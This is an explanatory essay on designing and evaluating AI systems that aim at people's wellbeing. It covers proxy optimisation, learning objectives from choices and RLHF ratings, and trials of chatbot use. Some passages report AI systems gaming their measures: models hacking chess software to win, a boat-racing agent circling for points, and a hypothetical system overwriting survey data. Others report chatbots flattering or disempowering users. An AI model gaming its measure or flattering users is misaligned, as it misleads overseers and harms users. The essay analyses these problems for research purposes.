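The benign case arises when the goal and the error both follow normal curves and the error varies less than the goal. Suppose they are independent, and the goal has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1. On average, 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 of an option's lead over the average score is then real, so options that score 10 points above average are about 8 points better than average. Among the very best options, the score is a poor guide to which is better, but all of them are good.

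Their example of the strong case combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error, and large errors mostly occur where the true value is small. In one version, the average true value is 1 across all options, about 1/400 across those that score above 20, and about 1/10,000 across those that score above 100. A system that searched harder for high scores would do worse than one that chose at random.

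The effect of optimising a measure depends on how its error is related to the goal, as well as on how heavy the error's tail is. Earlier work found that when the goal has a light tail and the error is heavy-tailed but independent of the goal, only the weak effect occurs: further optimisation is useless but not harmful. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the error depends on the goal in such a way that making the error's tail somewhat lighter causes the goal to fall faster. A designer therefore needs to know both how large the errors can be and whether they tend to occur where people are badly off.

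These results concern scores that can rise without limit, so they don't apply directly to a life satisfaction scale that stops at 10, where no single answer can be wrong by more than ten points. But once a system has pushed everybody's answer to 10, the scale can't distinguish people who are satisfied from people who answered 10 to be polite.

### Tampering with the measure

A system that acts on the world can also create new errors in its measure. Suppose five users of a service rate their life satisfaction 4 out of 10 and five rate it 8, for an average of 6. If the system helps each of the less satisfied users gain two points, the average rises to 7. If it annoys them until they stop answering, the average rises to 8. If it can write to the file that holds the answers, it can raise the average to 10. A system built only to maximise the recorded average would choose the last option because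 it gives the highest number.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes real cases of AI systems exploiting flaws in how people score them. An AI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. More recently, researchers told language models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to beat a chess program. When the models inferred that the program was too strong to beat fairly, they often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win. These models could surely have explained what winning at chess means, so understanding the goal did not stop them from cheating. This is evidence against Hibbard's hope that intelligence would be enough, although a chess score is a much cruder objective than the one he had in mind.

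A system that talks to survey respondents every day can influence their moods, their expectations and how they use the scale. It can do this even if the data are protected from tampering, for example by having another organisation run the survey and hold the results.

### What platforms have tried

Commercial platforms have added measures of wellbeing or satisfaction to the scores they use to rank content. Facebook's use of "meaningful social interactions" is the best documented case. According to the Partnership on AI post, the company's survey panel reported meaningful interactions off the platform as well as on it, so the new measure included some things that time on site doesn't. But Facebook didn't ask users whether this was the right measure.

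From 2012 to 2016, YouTube tried to reach a billion hours of viewing a day. During that period it also penalised clickbait (titles and images that attract clicks but disappoint viewers), and from around 2015 it added measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility", though it hasn't said exactly what these measure. Penalising clickbait reduced viewing at first, but viewing recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos. So the change may have been both more satisfying for viewers and more profitable in the long run, which would have made it easy to keep. The recovery doesn't show that viewers' lives improved, since viewing time may not be a good measure of that.

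The post recommends that companies involve the people most affected in choosing the measure, and keep reviewing it as conditions change. In its example, a gig-work platform could measure how steady each worker's income is and spread the available work so that fewer people have a bad week. If one worker earns £200 one week and £600 the next, while another earns the reverse, sharing the work evenly would give both £400 each week without changing either worker's total. Income stability is still a proxy, but it measures a specific harm that workers report, and a company can calculate it from its own records.

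### More measures and less pressure

The most natural remedy for a missing attribute is to add it. If the app's designers in the ten-hour example include friendship but give it only half its true weight, they maximise √x + ½√y. The user then spends eight hours on the app, and welfare is 4.24. This is much better than the 3.16 reached when friendship is left out, but no better than before the app began optimising.

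A minimum level can work better than an inaccurate weight. If the designers require the app to leave at least four hours for friends, it stops at x = 6, where welfare is 4.45, close to the best possible. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose safeguards of this kind in *Optimising for Flourishing*. They would measure physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and prevent gains in one area from hiding serious losses in another. They haven't tested the framework in a trial or estimated its weights from data, and they say it isn't ready to serve as a reward function for an AI system acting on its own.

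Averaging several measures of the same thing can also reduce error. If four measures have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the error in their average has a variance of a quarter. In the example with normal curves, the real share of a high score then rises from 0.8 to 4 ÷ 4.25, or about 0.94. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest research along these lines. But averaging does not reduce errors that the measures share, such as the tendency of both patients and doctors to ignore how long a procedure lasted.

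Heylighen doubts that adding measures can ever produce a complete objective, because even a simple purchase seems to involve endless considerations, and nobody could say exactly how to weight just 24 of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems also apply to a proxy that omits only one attribute. But a designer can reduce the harm by including the attributes most likely to decline if omitted.

Maier and colleagues would limit the optimisation itself, by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent. They argue that nobody can know in advance where a proxy will break down, because that would require a formal description of the true goal. In the ten-hour example, stopping anywhere between two and eight hours leaves the woman no worse off than at the start. But the same argument makes it hard to set the limit, since nobody can be sure of stopping before a point they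 can't locate. A cautious limit also gives up benefits whenever the proxy is good. For a news feed, monitoring may be better than a fixed limit, because the owners can see what happens and reverse it. The case for a limit is stronger when mistakes are irreversible.

### Uncertainty about the objective

A system could also treat the objective it receives as incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives with legal contracts, which rarely cover every situation because writing a complete one is impossible or too expensive. People who sign contracts plan to renegotiate or rely on a court to fill the gaps later. Designers could likewise plan to revise an objective as they learn more.

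Suppose the system in the ten-hour example thinks there is an even chance that time with friends matters to the woman as much as time on the app, and an even chance that it doesn't matter at all. If it maximises her expected welfare, it acts as though friendship had half its weight and stops at eight hours. Uncertainty alone therefore leads to the same result as the badly weighted proxy.

Asking her brings a larger benefit. If friendship matters, the system can choose five hours instead of eight, and her welfare is 4.47 instead of 4.24. If it doesn't, the system can choose ten, and her welfare is 3.16 instead of 2.83. The average gain is about 0.28, so asking is worthwhile unless the question itself lowers her welfare by more than that. A system certain that only the app mattered would have no reason to ask.

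This works only if the system has considered the possibility that friendship matters. A system that is unsure whether she prefers videos or music, and has never represented her friends at all, will ask the wrong question. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore let the person in their model change the proxy at regular intervals, in response to how things have turned out. They show that this can produce gains even if the robot takes the worst possible path for the person between revisions. It requires somebody to notice what is running short and to have the power to change the objective. (Learning the objective from people's choices and ratings is a way of automating part of this.)

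### Maximising people's power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that AI systems increase people's ability to pursue whatever goals they might have, instead of measuring welfare. The system considers many possible goals rather than trying to learn a person's actual ones, which Heitzig and Potham regard as changeable and impossible to identify reliably. For each possible goal, it estimates the probability that the person would achieve it if she tried. It then raises each probability to a power greater than one, such as 2, and adds up the results.

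Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1² + 1² = 2, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, scores 4 × 0.5² = 1. Reliable control therefore scores higher than a wider range of uncertain outcomes.

One version of the formula combines people's scores by adding up their reciprocals and making the sum as small as possible. If Ann scores 2 and Cy scores 8, the sum is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. One more point for Ann lowers it to 0.458, while one more for Cy lowers it only to 0.611, so the system helps Ann first. As a precaution against errors in the measure, the system also maximises "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always the highest-scoring one.

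The proposal deals well with adaptive preferences. Schooling gives the woman who never went to school more goals she could achieve, whether or not she currently wants them, so her score rises. The measure also accounts for human weakness, and gives an app no credit for being hard to put down. Suppose Dana, who wishes she used her video app less, would manage a quiet evening only 40 per cent of the time if she tried. A tool that raised this to 90 per cent would increase that goal's contribution from 0.16 to 0.81.

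But power is not the same as welfare, since a person in constant pain may have many options and a bad life, and people sometimes do better with fewer choices. The formula also counts possible goals equally, so the result depends on how the designer divides them up. If ten flavours of ice cream count as ten goals and becoming a nurse counts as one, a system could favour a new ice cream shop over a nursing school. The designer could group the flavours into a single goal, but only by judging that the differences between them matter less to people's lives than the differences between other goals.

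Heitzig and Potham conclude that their objective might be safer than maximising utility directly. Safety is the best argument for it, because a system that misjudges what is good for people does less lasting damage if they can still change its instructions, refuse or leave.

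## Learning the objective from people's choices and ratings

Designers who can't write down everything that matters to people can have a system learn it instead, either from what people do or from which of its answers they prefer. Both methods need assumptions about how choices and ratings relate to what is good for people.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward. If a cyclist goes ten minutes out of her way every morning to avoid a main road, the system may infer that avoiding the road is worth at least ten minutes to her. It could then plan quiet routes for her in a city she has never visited, where a record of her usual turns would be useless.

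The simplest version assumes that people always choose the option they value most. Many later methods assume only that people are more likely to choose options they value more. Under the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. With two options, people pick the better one 73 per cent of the time if it is worth one unit more than the other, and 95 per cent of the time if it is worth three units more.

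*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using this method to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning may learn to want coffee for itself. That is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, people who act efficiently are often poor teachers. Someone who makes her coffee quickly doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long.

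Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore treat learning as a game with two players who receive the same payoff. Only the person knows what the payoff depends on, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In their example, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she thinks only of her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way concludes that she probably has a clear preference for staples, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot learns that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

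They also simulated people teaching a robot to navigate a grid, using 500 different sets of rewards. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that simply earned the most reward. The theory assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, and that the person knows her own reward and acts on it rationally. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games. The method also lets designers drop the assumption that the person is rational, provided the robot has some other account of how she chooses.

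### The broken diet

Suppose Grace tells her friends she is on a diet but eats cake on four evenings out of five. Her odds of eating cake are 4 to 1, so a system that uses the formula above will infer that cake is worth ln 4 (about 1.39) units more to her than no cake, and will always keep cake in the house.

Another designer might assume that evening temptation adds 2 units to the pull of cake without making it better for her. That system will infer that the value of cake to Grace is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so she is better off without it, and will keep it out of the house. Both explanations fit her behaviour perfectly and make the same predictions about tomorrow evening. Further observations would not show which is right, because the data determine only the sum of cake's value to her and the effect of temptation.

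Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They split the explanation of behaviour into a reward, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. This is true even if the system knows what Grace would do in every possible situation.

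Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that this doesn't help, because some of the shortest explanations are absurd. One is that Grace wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and a third is that she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. Each of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to include details such as when her willpower fails and by how much, so it is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

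They also show that every sensible explanation has a mirror image of about the same length, in which both the goals and the planning are reversed. In this version, Grace wants to ruin her diet and is bad at it in exactly the way that would produce her actual behaviour. So a system can't use a preference for simple explanations to decide whether to support the diet or sabotage it.

Talking is also behaviour, so a system that believes Grace when she says she is on a diet has to assume that what she says at breakfast is better evidence of what she wants than what she eats at night. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone can't supply them. People clearly make them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The theorem therefore leaves open whether machines can learn what people want, but it shows that designers have to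 add assumptions to the data. A rule that gives calm statements priority over late-night choices is a view about welfare, close to Haybron and Tiberius's view that values count for more than passing urges.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers of chatbots rely heavily on people's judgements of answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey from June 2026, describe the standard form of RLHF:

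1. Developers start with a language model that has learned from a large body of text and usually from examples of good answers.
2. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better of two. Many people do this for many prompts.
3. The developers train a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
4. They train the language model to write answers with high scores, while penalising it for moving too far from the original model.

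The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that someone prefers y to another answer z is

P(y beats z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

With only two options, this is the same formula as for noisy choices in inverse reinforcement learning. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If y and z are the only answers and two thirds of people prefer y, the best fit is a score for y that is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the score for z, because the formula then gives y a probability of two thirds.

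The last step can greatly magnify a small gap. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. If the model was originally equally likely to give either answer, then with β at 1 it becomes twice as likely to give y as z. With β at 5, it becomes 2⁵ = 32 times as likely, so a view held by a third of people appears in only 3 per cent of answers.

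### Why RLHF ranks answers by Borda score

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone shares one set of scores and treats disagreement as noise. When people really do disagree, fitting the model amounts to ranking the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda described in the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival.

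Once training has found the best-fitting rewards, no small change to any answer's reward can improve the fit. By calculus, this means that each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The formula predicts more wins for answers with higher rewards, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward.

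Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to lend her brother £5,000, and five people compare three possible answers. Three of them prefer refusing, then a small loan, then the whole sum. The other two prefer a small loan, then the whole sum, then refusing.

| Answer | Against refusing | Against a small loan | Against the whole sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Lend a small amount | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
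| Lend the whole sum | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The small loan gets the highest reward, although most people would rather she refused. This may be a good result, since nobody ranks it last. But critics of Borda's rule complain that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The result also depends on which alternatives the developers include. If the model writes three paraphrases of the refusal, and people choose at random between the versions, the small loan's average falls to (4 × 0.4 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.52. Each refusal now averages (3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = 0.54, so refusing wins, even though nobody's opinion has changed. This is a practical problem because language models produce paraphrases easily. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to others, but the designer then has to decide which answers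 count as similar.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many answers share, which introduces other errors. Researchers have constructed cases in which everyone prefers one answer to another, but a simple reward model gives the preferred answer the lower score.

### Strong and weak preferences

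With only two options, the system picks whichever wins the vote. Ben and Cy do better under programme B and Ann does better under A, so if each votes for the programme that is better for them, B wins by 2 to 1. B also has the higher total life satisfaction, 18 to 17. If A raised Ann to 7 instead of 4, A would have the higher total, with 7 + 5 + 8 = 20 against 2 + 7 + 9 = 18 for B, but B would still win the vote by 2 to 1. The reward model would learn the same gap of 0.69 in both cases.

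Noise in people's choices carries some information about how strongly they feel, but not enough here for A to be picked more often than B. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with one point of life satisfaction equal to one unit of value. When A gives Ann two points more than B, she still picks B 12 per cent of the time, while Ben picks it 88 per cent of the time and Cy 73 per cent, for an average of 58 per cent. When A gives Ann five points more, she picks B less than 1 per cent of the time, and the average falls to 54 per cent. However much Ann stands to lose, the average can't fall below about 53.7 per cent, because her probability of picking B can't go below zero.

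In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give a similar example with larger groups. Seventy per cent of people gain one unit from an option, and 30 per cent lose three or more. RLHF recommends the option even if the losses are enormous. In a more general model, they show that RLHF gives less weight to people who choose consistently than to people who waver, so those with the strongest preferences can have the least influence.

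Their remedy is to fit only which answer the majority prefers in each pair, not the size of the majority. They prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility (the kind of total that Harsanyi's theorem supports) if people's differences from the average are symmetrical. In a simulation with artificial users modelled on real people, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. But it would still choose B over the improved version of A, because one person has a lot to lose and two have a little to gain, so the differences are not symmetrical.

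### How much welfare a vote can lose

Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, measure the loss in average utility with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the system chooses, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. A distortion of 10 means the system might deliver an average utility of 0.08 when 0.8 was possible.

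Halpern and his co-authors report bounds on distortion that Paul Gölz and others proved for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. The bounds depend on η, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. If η is 10, someone who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.5 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and someone who values them at 0.9 and 0.1 almost always does. When η is large and RLHF has no penalty for moving away from the original model, its worst-case distortion is at least about η and at most some multiple of η². No method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

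If we apply these formulas roughly to η = 10, RLHF can lose a factor of ten or more, while the best possible method can lose a factor of five. The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably, because when people almost never choose the answer they like less, a slight preference and a strong one produce the same vote. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower figure. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, rather than giving each answer a score. If one answer beats every other by majority, the method always gives that answer. It would therefore advise refusing the loan, where RLHF would advise a small one, and it would choose programme B. Although it has the best worst-case guarantee, it would leave Ann at 2 when programme A would have raised her to 7, because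 the votes don't show how much she would gain.

### A second comparison

Asking each person one more question can recover some of this information. For example, everyone in one town might be indifferent between two answers and choose by tossing a coin, while in another town half the people strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. Asking each person once gives a split of about 50–50 in both towns. If the researchers repeat the question later, about half the people in the indifferent town will change their answer, but almost nobody in the divided town will.

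A second question could show whether A leaves Ann at 4 or 7 by asking her to choose between A and a version of B that gives her three extra points, which would put her at 5. She will choose the improved B if A leaves her at 4, but stay with A if it leaves her at 7. Repeating the first question would not distinguish these cases, because she would pick A again in both.

According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people of each type there are, under fairly mild conditions on how people's preferences vary. A designer can then use any social welfare function, including one that gives priority to people who are badly off. One comparison per person doesn't allow this, however many people answer. But Ann's answers still show only how her gains compare with one another, not how they compare with other people's, which is the problem Robbins raised.

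Developers can also handle disagreement by giving different people different answers. They can train several reward models or adjust one to each user. This works for the question about the brother's loan, because the woman who asks can say what matters to her. It can't settle the choice between the two programmes, because the system can fund only one and the choice affects everybody. Personalised answers may also reinforce what people already believe.

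### When people approve of answers that harm them

Even one person's ratings can be a poor guide to her own welfare. People usually rate an answer straight after reading it, but the effects of advice may take months to appear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that immediate ratings work well when success can be seen at once, as with a program that runs, but badly for advice about relationships and difficult decisions. A person seeking such advice may give the best rating to the answer she wanted to hear.

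Training a system on such ratings rewards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them when the evidence doesn't justify it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update flattered users excessively. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Studies by Cheng and colleagues, which Anderson and Kumar's team cite, found that chatbots endorse questionable views of a situation far more often than people do, and that flattering models made users more dependent on the system and less willing to act for the benefit of others. A response that a user approves of can therefore harm people who never rate the conversation, such as a friend she has quarrelled with.

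Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the team used Claude to classify the conversations. They looked for conversations that might disempower a user by distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her value judgements with the system's, or leading her to act against her own values. For example, if a woman asked whether her partner was manipulating her, the chatbot might say yes without knowing enough, tell her to put her own protection first, and write an angry message for her to send.

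Severe cases were rare. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a news report on the study, gives rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. However, around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three. These figures measure potential harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did afterwards.

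Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for all three kinds of disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were below average when the conversation showed that someone had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Some users sent messages that the chatbot had written, and later told it that they should have trusted their own intuition. But users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average.

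The low ratings after regrettable actions partly result from the method, since the researchers often found these cases by looking for expressions of regret. They also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Still, if users had noticed and disliked this kind of influence at the time, they would probably have given lower ratings. The finding about false beliefs is the most worrying, because someone who doesn't know an answer has misled her has no reason to rate it lower.

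Developers don't use raw ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to disempower users, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answer the reward model scored highest from samples of increasing size. The share of selected answers that were disempowering changed little as the samples grew. On these artificial prompts, training with that reward model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't correct it either.

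### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics conclude that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what human values contain, and that a person's values may not fit on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. For instance, a good financial adviser warns a client about a risky investment even if the client would rather hear that it is safe, so on this view the client's satisfaction with the conversation is not enough to judge the adviser's work.

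The main reason to keep preferences as the target is that the alternatives give somebody else authority over the user's life. Sharma and colleagues share this concern, although their results show what is wrong with approval ratings. They hold that people have to discover their own values, and that even a well-meaning system can disempower someone by substituting its judgement for hers. Role-based standards don't avoid the problem of combining preferences, because people will disagree about what the standards should be. Halpern and colleagues make this point about the written principles that some companies use to train chatbots, which themselves come from combining many people's preferences.

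A defender of preferences can also say that the evidence counts only against momentary approval. The users who regretted sending a message had a considered preference that conflicted with their first reaction, and a system could aim to satisfy the considered one. This is a good answer for those users, but it doesn't help the users who came to believe something false and remained satisfied, because they might approve again if asked later. For them, the defender has to appeal to what they would want if informed, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a system can't infer this from behaviour without further assumptions.

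Anderson, Kumar and their co-authors propose a middle course in which companies offer an optional mode that developers train and test on longer-term results, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Users would choose whether the system should carry out requests, think problems through with them, or challenge them as a coach would. The system would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. Longer-term results are slow and expensive to measure, so developers would have far less data than they get from ratings. It would also be hard to tell which of many conversations had produced a given result.

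Grace could use this mode to choose a coach that questions her about the cake. The system would then be following her preference about how it should respond to her other preferences. The designer would still have to decide what the system should do when she overrules the coach at eleven at night.

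## Checking whether users are in fact better off

People can approve of a system that does them no good, so their ratings alone can't show whether it has helped them. To find out, researchers have to measure how its users are doing and estimate how they would have been doing without it.

### The choices in an outcome study

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that helps people plan their week. New users rate their life satisfaction at 5 on average when they sign up and at 6 three months later. The chatbot may have caused little of this rise, because people often look for help when things are going badly, and bad patches tend to end. If similar people who never used it went from 5 to 5.8 over the same three months, the best estimate of its effect is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points.

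That estimate is only as good as the match between the two groups. Random assignment gives the best match because it doesn't depend on anyone's health, income or friends. Without it, researchers can adjust only for the differences they know about. The choice of comparison also determines what the study measures. For example, a chatbot may help a lonely person more than an evening alone would, but less than a phone call to her sister.

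Detecting a small effect takes a large study. By a common rule of thumb, a simple comparison with about 16 ÷ d² people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, the chatbot's 0.2-point effect is 0.1 standard deviations, and the company needs about 1,600 people in each group. For an effect three times as large, it would need fewer than 200 in each.

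The choice of measure matters because a system can improve one part of a person's life and leave the rest unchanged. But researchers who try many measures are likely to find an apparent effect by chance. If a chatbot has no effect and a team tests it on 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one result is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Many teams therefore preregister their studies, which means publishing their main measures and hypotheses before they collect data.

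### Two weeks without AI

The strongest evidence so far comes from taking AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84 per cent used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected messages sent from participants' ChatGPT accounts on other devices. The researchers asked the comparison group to stop for a day so that both groups would have similar expectations of the study and similar reasons to stay in it.

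Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. That difference would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 46th percentile. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered again.

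The 14-day group also reported more social support and saw more people in person. According to the abstract, they spent more time socialising too, but the average difference over the fortnight was not statistically significant. The gap did widen significantly from day to day. Time spent working didn't change detectably.

In about 8 per cent of the written answers from the 14-day group, participants said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe. In 42 per cent, they reported little or no change in their social lives.

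The break had no detectable effect on people's emotional state or on a broader measure of wellbeing, either at the time or two weeks later. A hedonist would therefore see no clear gain, while a list theorist who counts friendship separately would see a small one. The 14-day group felt more competent and autonomous at the later survey but not at the end of the break, so a study that stopped after a fortnight would have missed the difference.

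Dropout is the most serious worry about the result. About 14 per cent of the 14-day group left before the final survey of the main study, compared with 26 per cent of the one-day group. Suppose the break did nothing, so that the average change in loneliness was zero among all the people who started in each group, but those who left had become five points less lonely, perhaps because they were out with friends instead of answering surveys. The 74 per cent who stayed in the one-day group would then be about 1.8 points lonelier on average than before (26 × 5 ÷ 74), and the 86 per cent who stayed in the 14-day group would be about 0.8 points lonelier (14 × 5 ÷ 86). Dropout would then produce a gap of 0.9 points, nearly the whole effect, even though AI had no influence on anyone's loneliness.

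A five-point change is half a standard deviation, far larger than anything the trial found, so dropout on its own probably doesn't explain the result. Zhao and her colleagues also reweighted the data to account for the kinds of people who had left, and got similar estimates. Reweighting corrects for differences in people's earlier answers, but not for changes after their last survey.

Smaller doubts remain. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Those in the 14-day group earned an $80 bonus for complying, while the others earned $5.71, though extra money would more plausibly have affected their mood than their loneliness, and their mood didn't change. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations. Measuring people repeatedly made the estimates more precise, but when a study of this size finds a much smaller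 effect than it was designed to detect, the estimate is more likely to be too large than too small. The main analysis also differed from the preregistered one, but the researchers disclose this and report checks that gave similar results.

The trial also excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week to give up AI. Those people may benefit most from it, and a desire theorist would especially want to know about them. The trial cannot show what life would be like for people who had never used AI, because someone who stops for two weeks still has habits formed over months of use and colleagues who carry on using it.

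### Trials that provide a chatbot

Other researchers have given people a chatbot instead of taking one away. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which randomly assigned 981 people to type to ChatGPT, speak to it with a neutral voice, or speak to it with a more expressive one. Participants were also assigned to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones, or whatever they liked.

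People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. But participants decided how long to use it beyond a short daily minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. This finding is therefore observational, even though the trial was randomised. The random assignment supports only comparisons between the chatbot versions and between the kinds of conversation. Because every group had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than going without.

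A person can also follow an AI's advice without benefiting from it. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and others in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but their wellbeing did not improve.

### Surveys of users

For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 active users in the United States of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Some of the team also worked on the deactivation trial. Of those surveyed, 237 also shared their chat histories, about 465,000 messages in total, and the researchers used a statistical correction in case those who shared chats differed from the rest. People who used the chatbots for companionship tended to report lower wellbeing.

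A single survey can't show whether companionship with a chatbot or low wellbeing came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, surveyed users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, with the statistical link running through less contact with other people. This is consistent with companions displacing friends, but something else could cause both the companionship and the lower wellbeing. A man whose marriage is failing may turn to a chatbot, see fewer people and become unhappier, all because of the marriage. The researchers also changed their question between the surveys. They first asked for each person's main use of the chatbots, then asked people to rate several uses separately, because many had more than one. Part of any apparent change in companionship could therefore come from the new wording.

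Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) reports a survey of the company's own users. In March 2026, 2,192 people answered questions about their life satisfaction, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships, and 624 of them answered again in September. According to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), wellbeing was almost unrelated to how much time people spent using Claude, how many conversations they had or how long they had been users. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* adds that there was no sign of lower wellbeing even among the heaviest 1 per cent of users, though that is only about 22 people if it means 1 per cent of the sample.

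AI use can affect wellbeing even when a survey shows no relation between the two. Suppose people whose life satisfaction would otherwise be 5 use Claude for two hours a day and gain a point from it, while people at 6 hardly use it. Everyone then reports 6, and the survey shows no relation. The result would be the same if the heavy users would otherwise be at 7 and had lost a point from using it.

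How people used AI was more closely related to their wellbeing. Those who described their use as deliberate and under their control scored higher on all four measures. The strongest correlation was with self-knowledge, at 0.36, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). This is a moderate correlation, in which one score accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in the other (0.36² ≈ 0.13). But people rated both things in the same survey, and someone who feels in charge of her life will probably say so in both answers.

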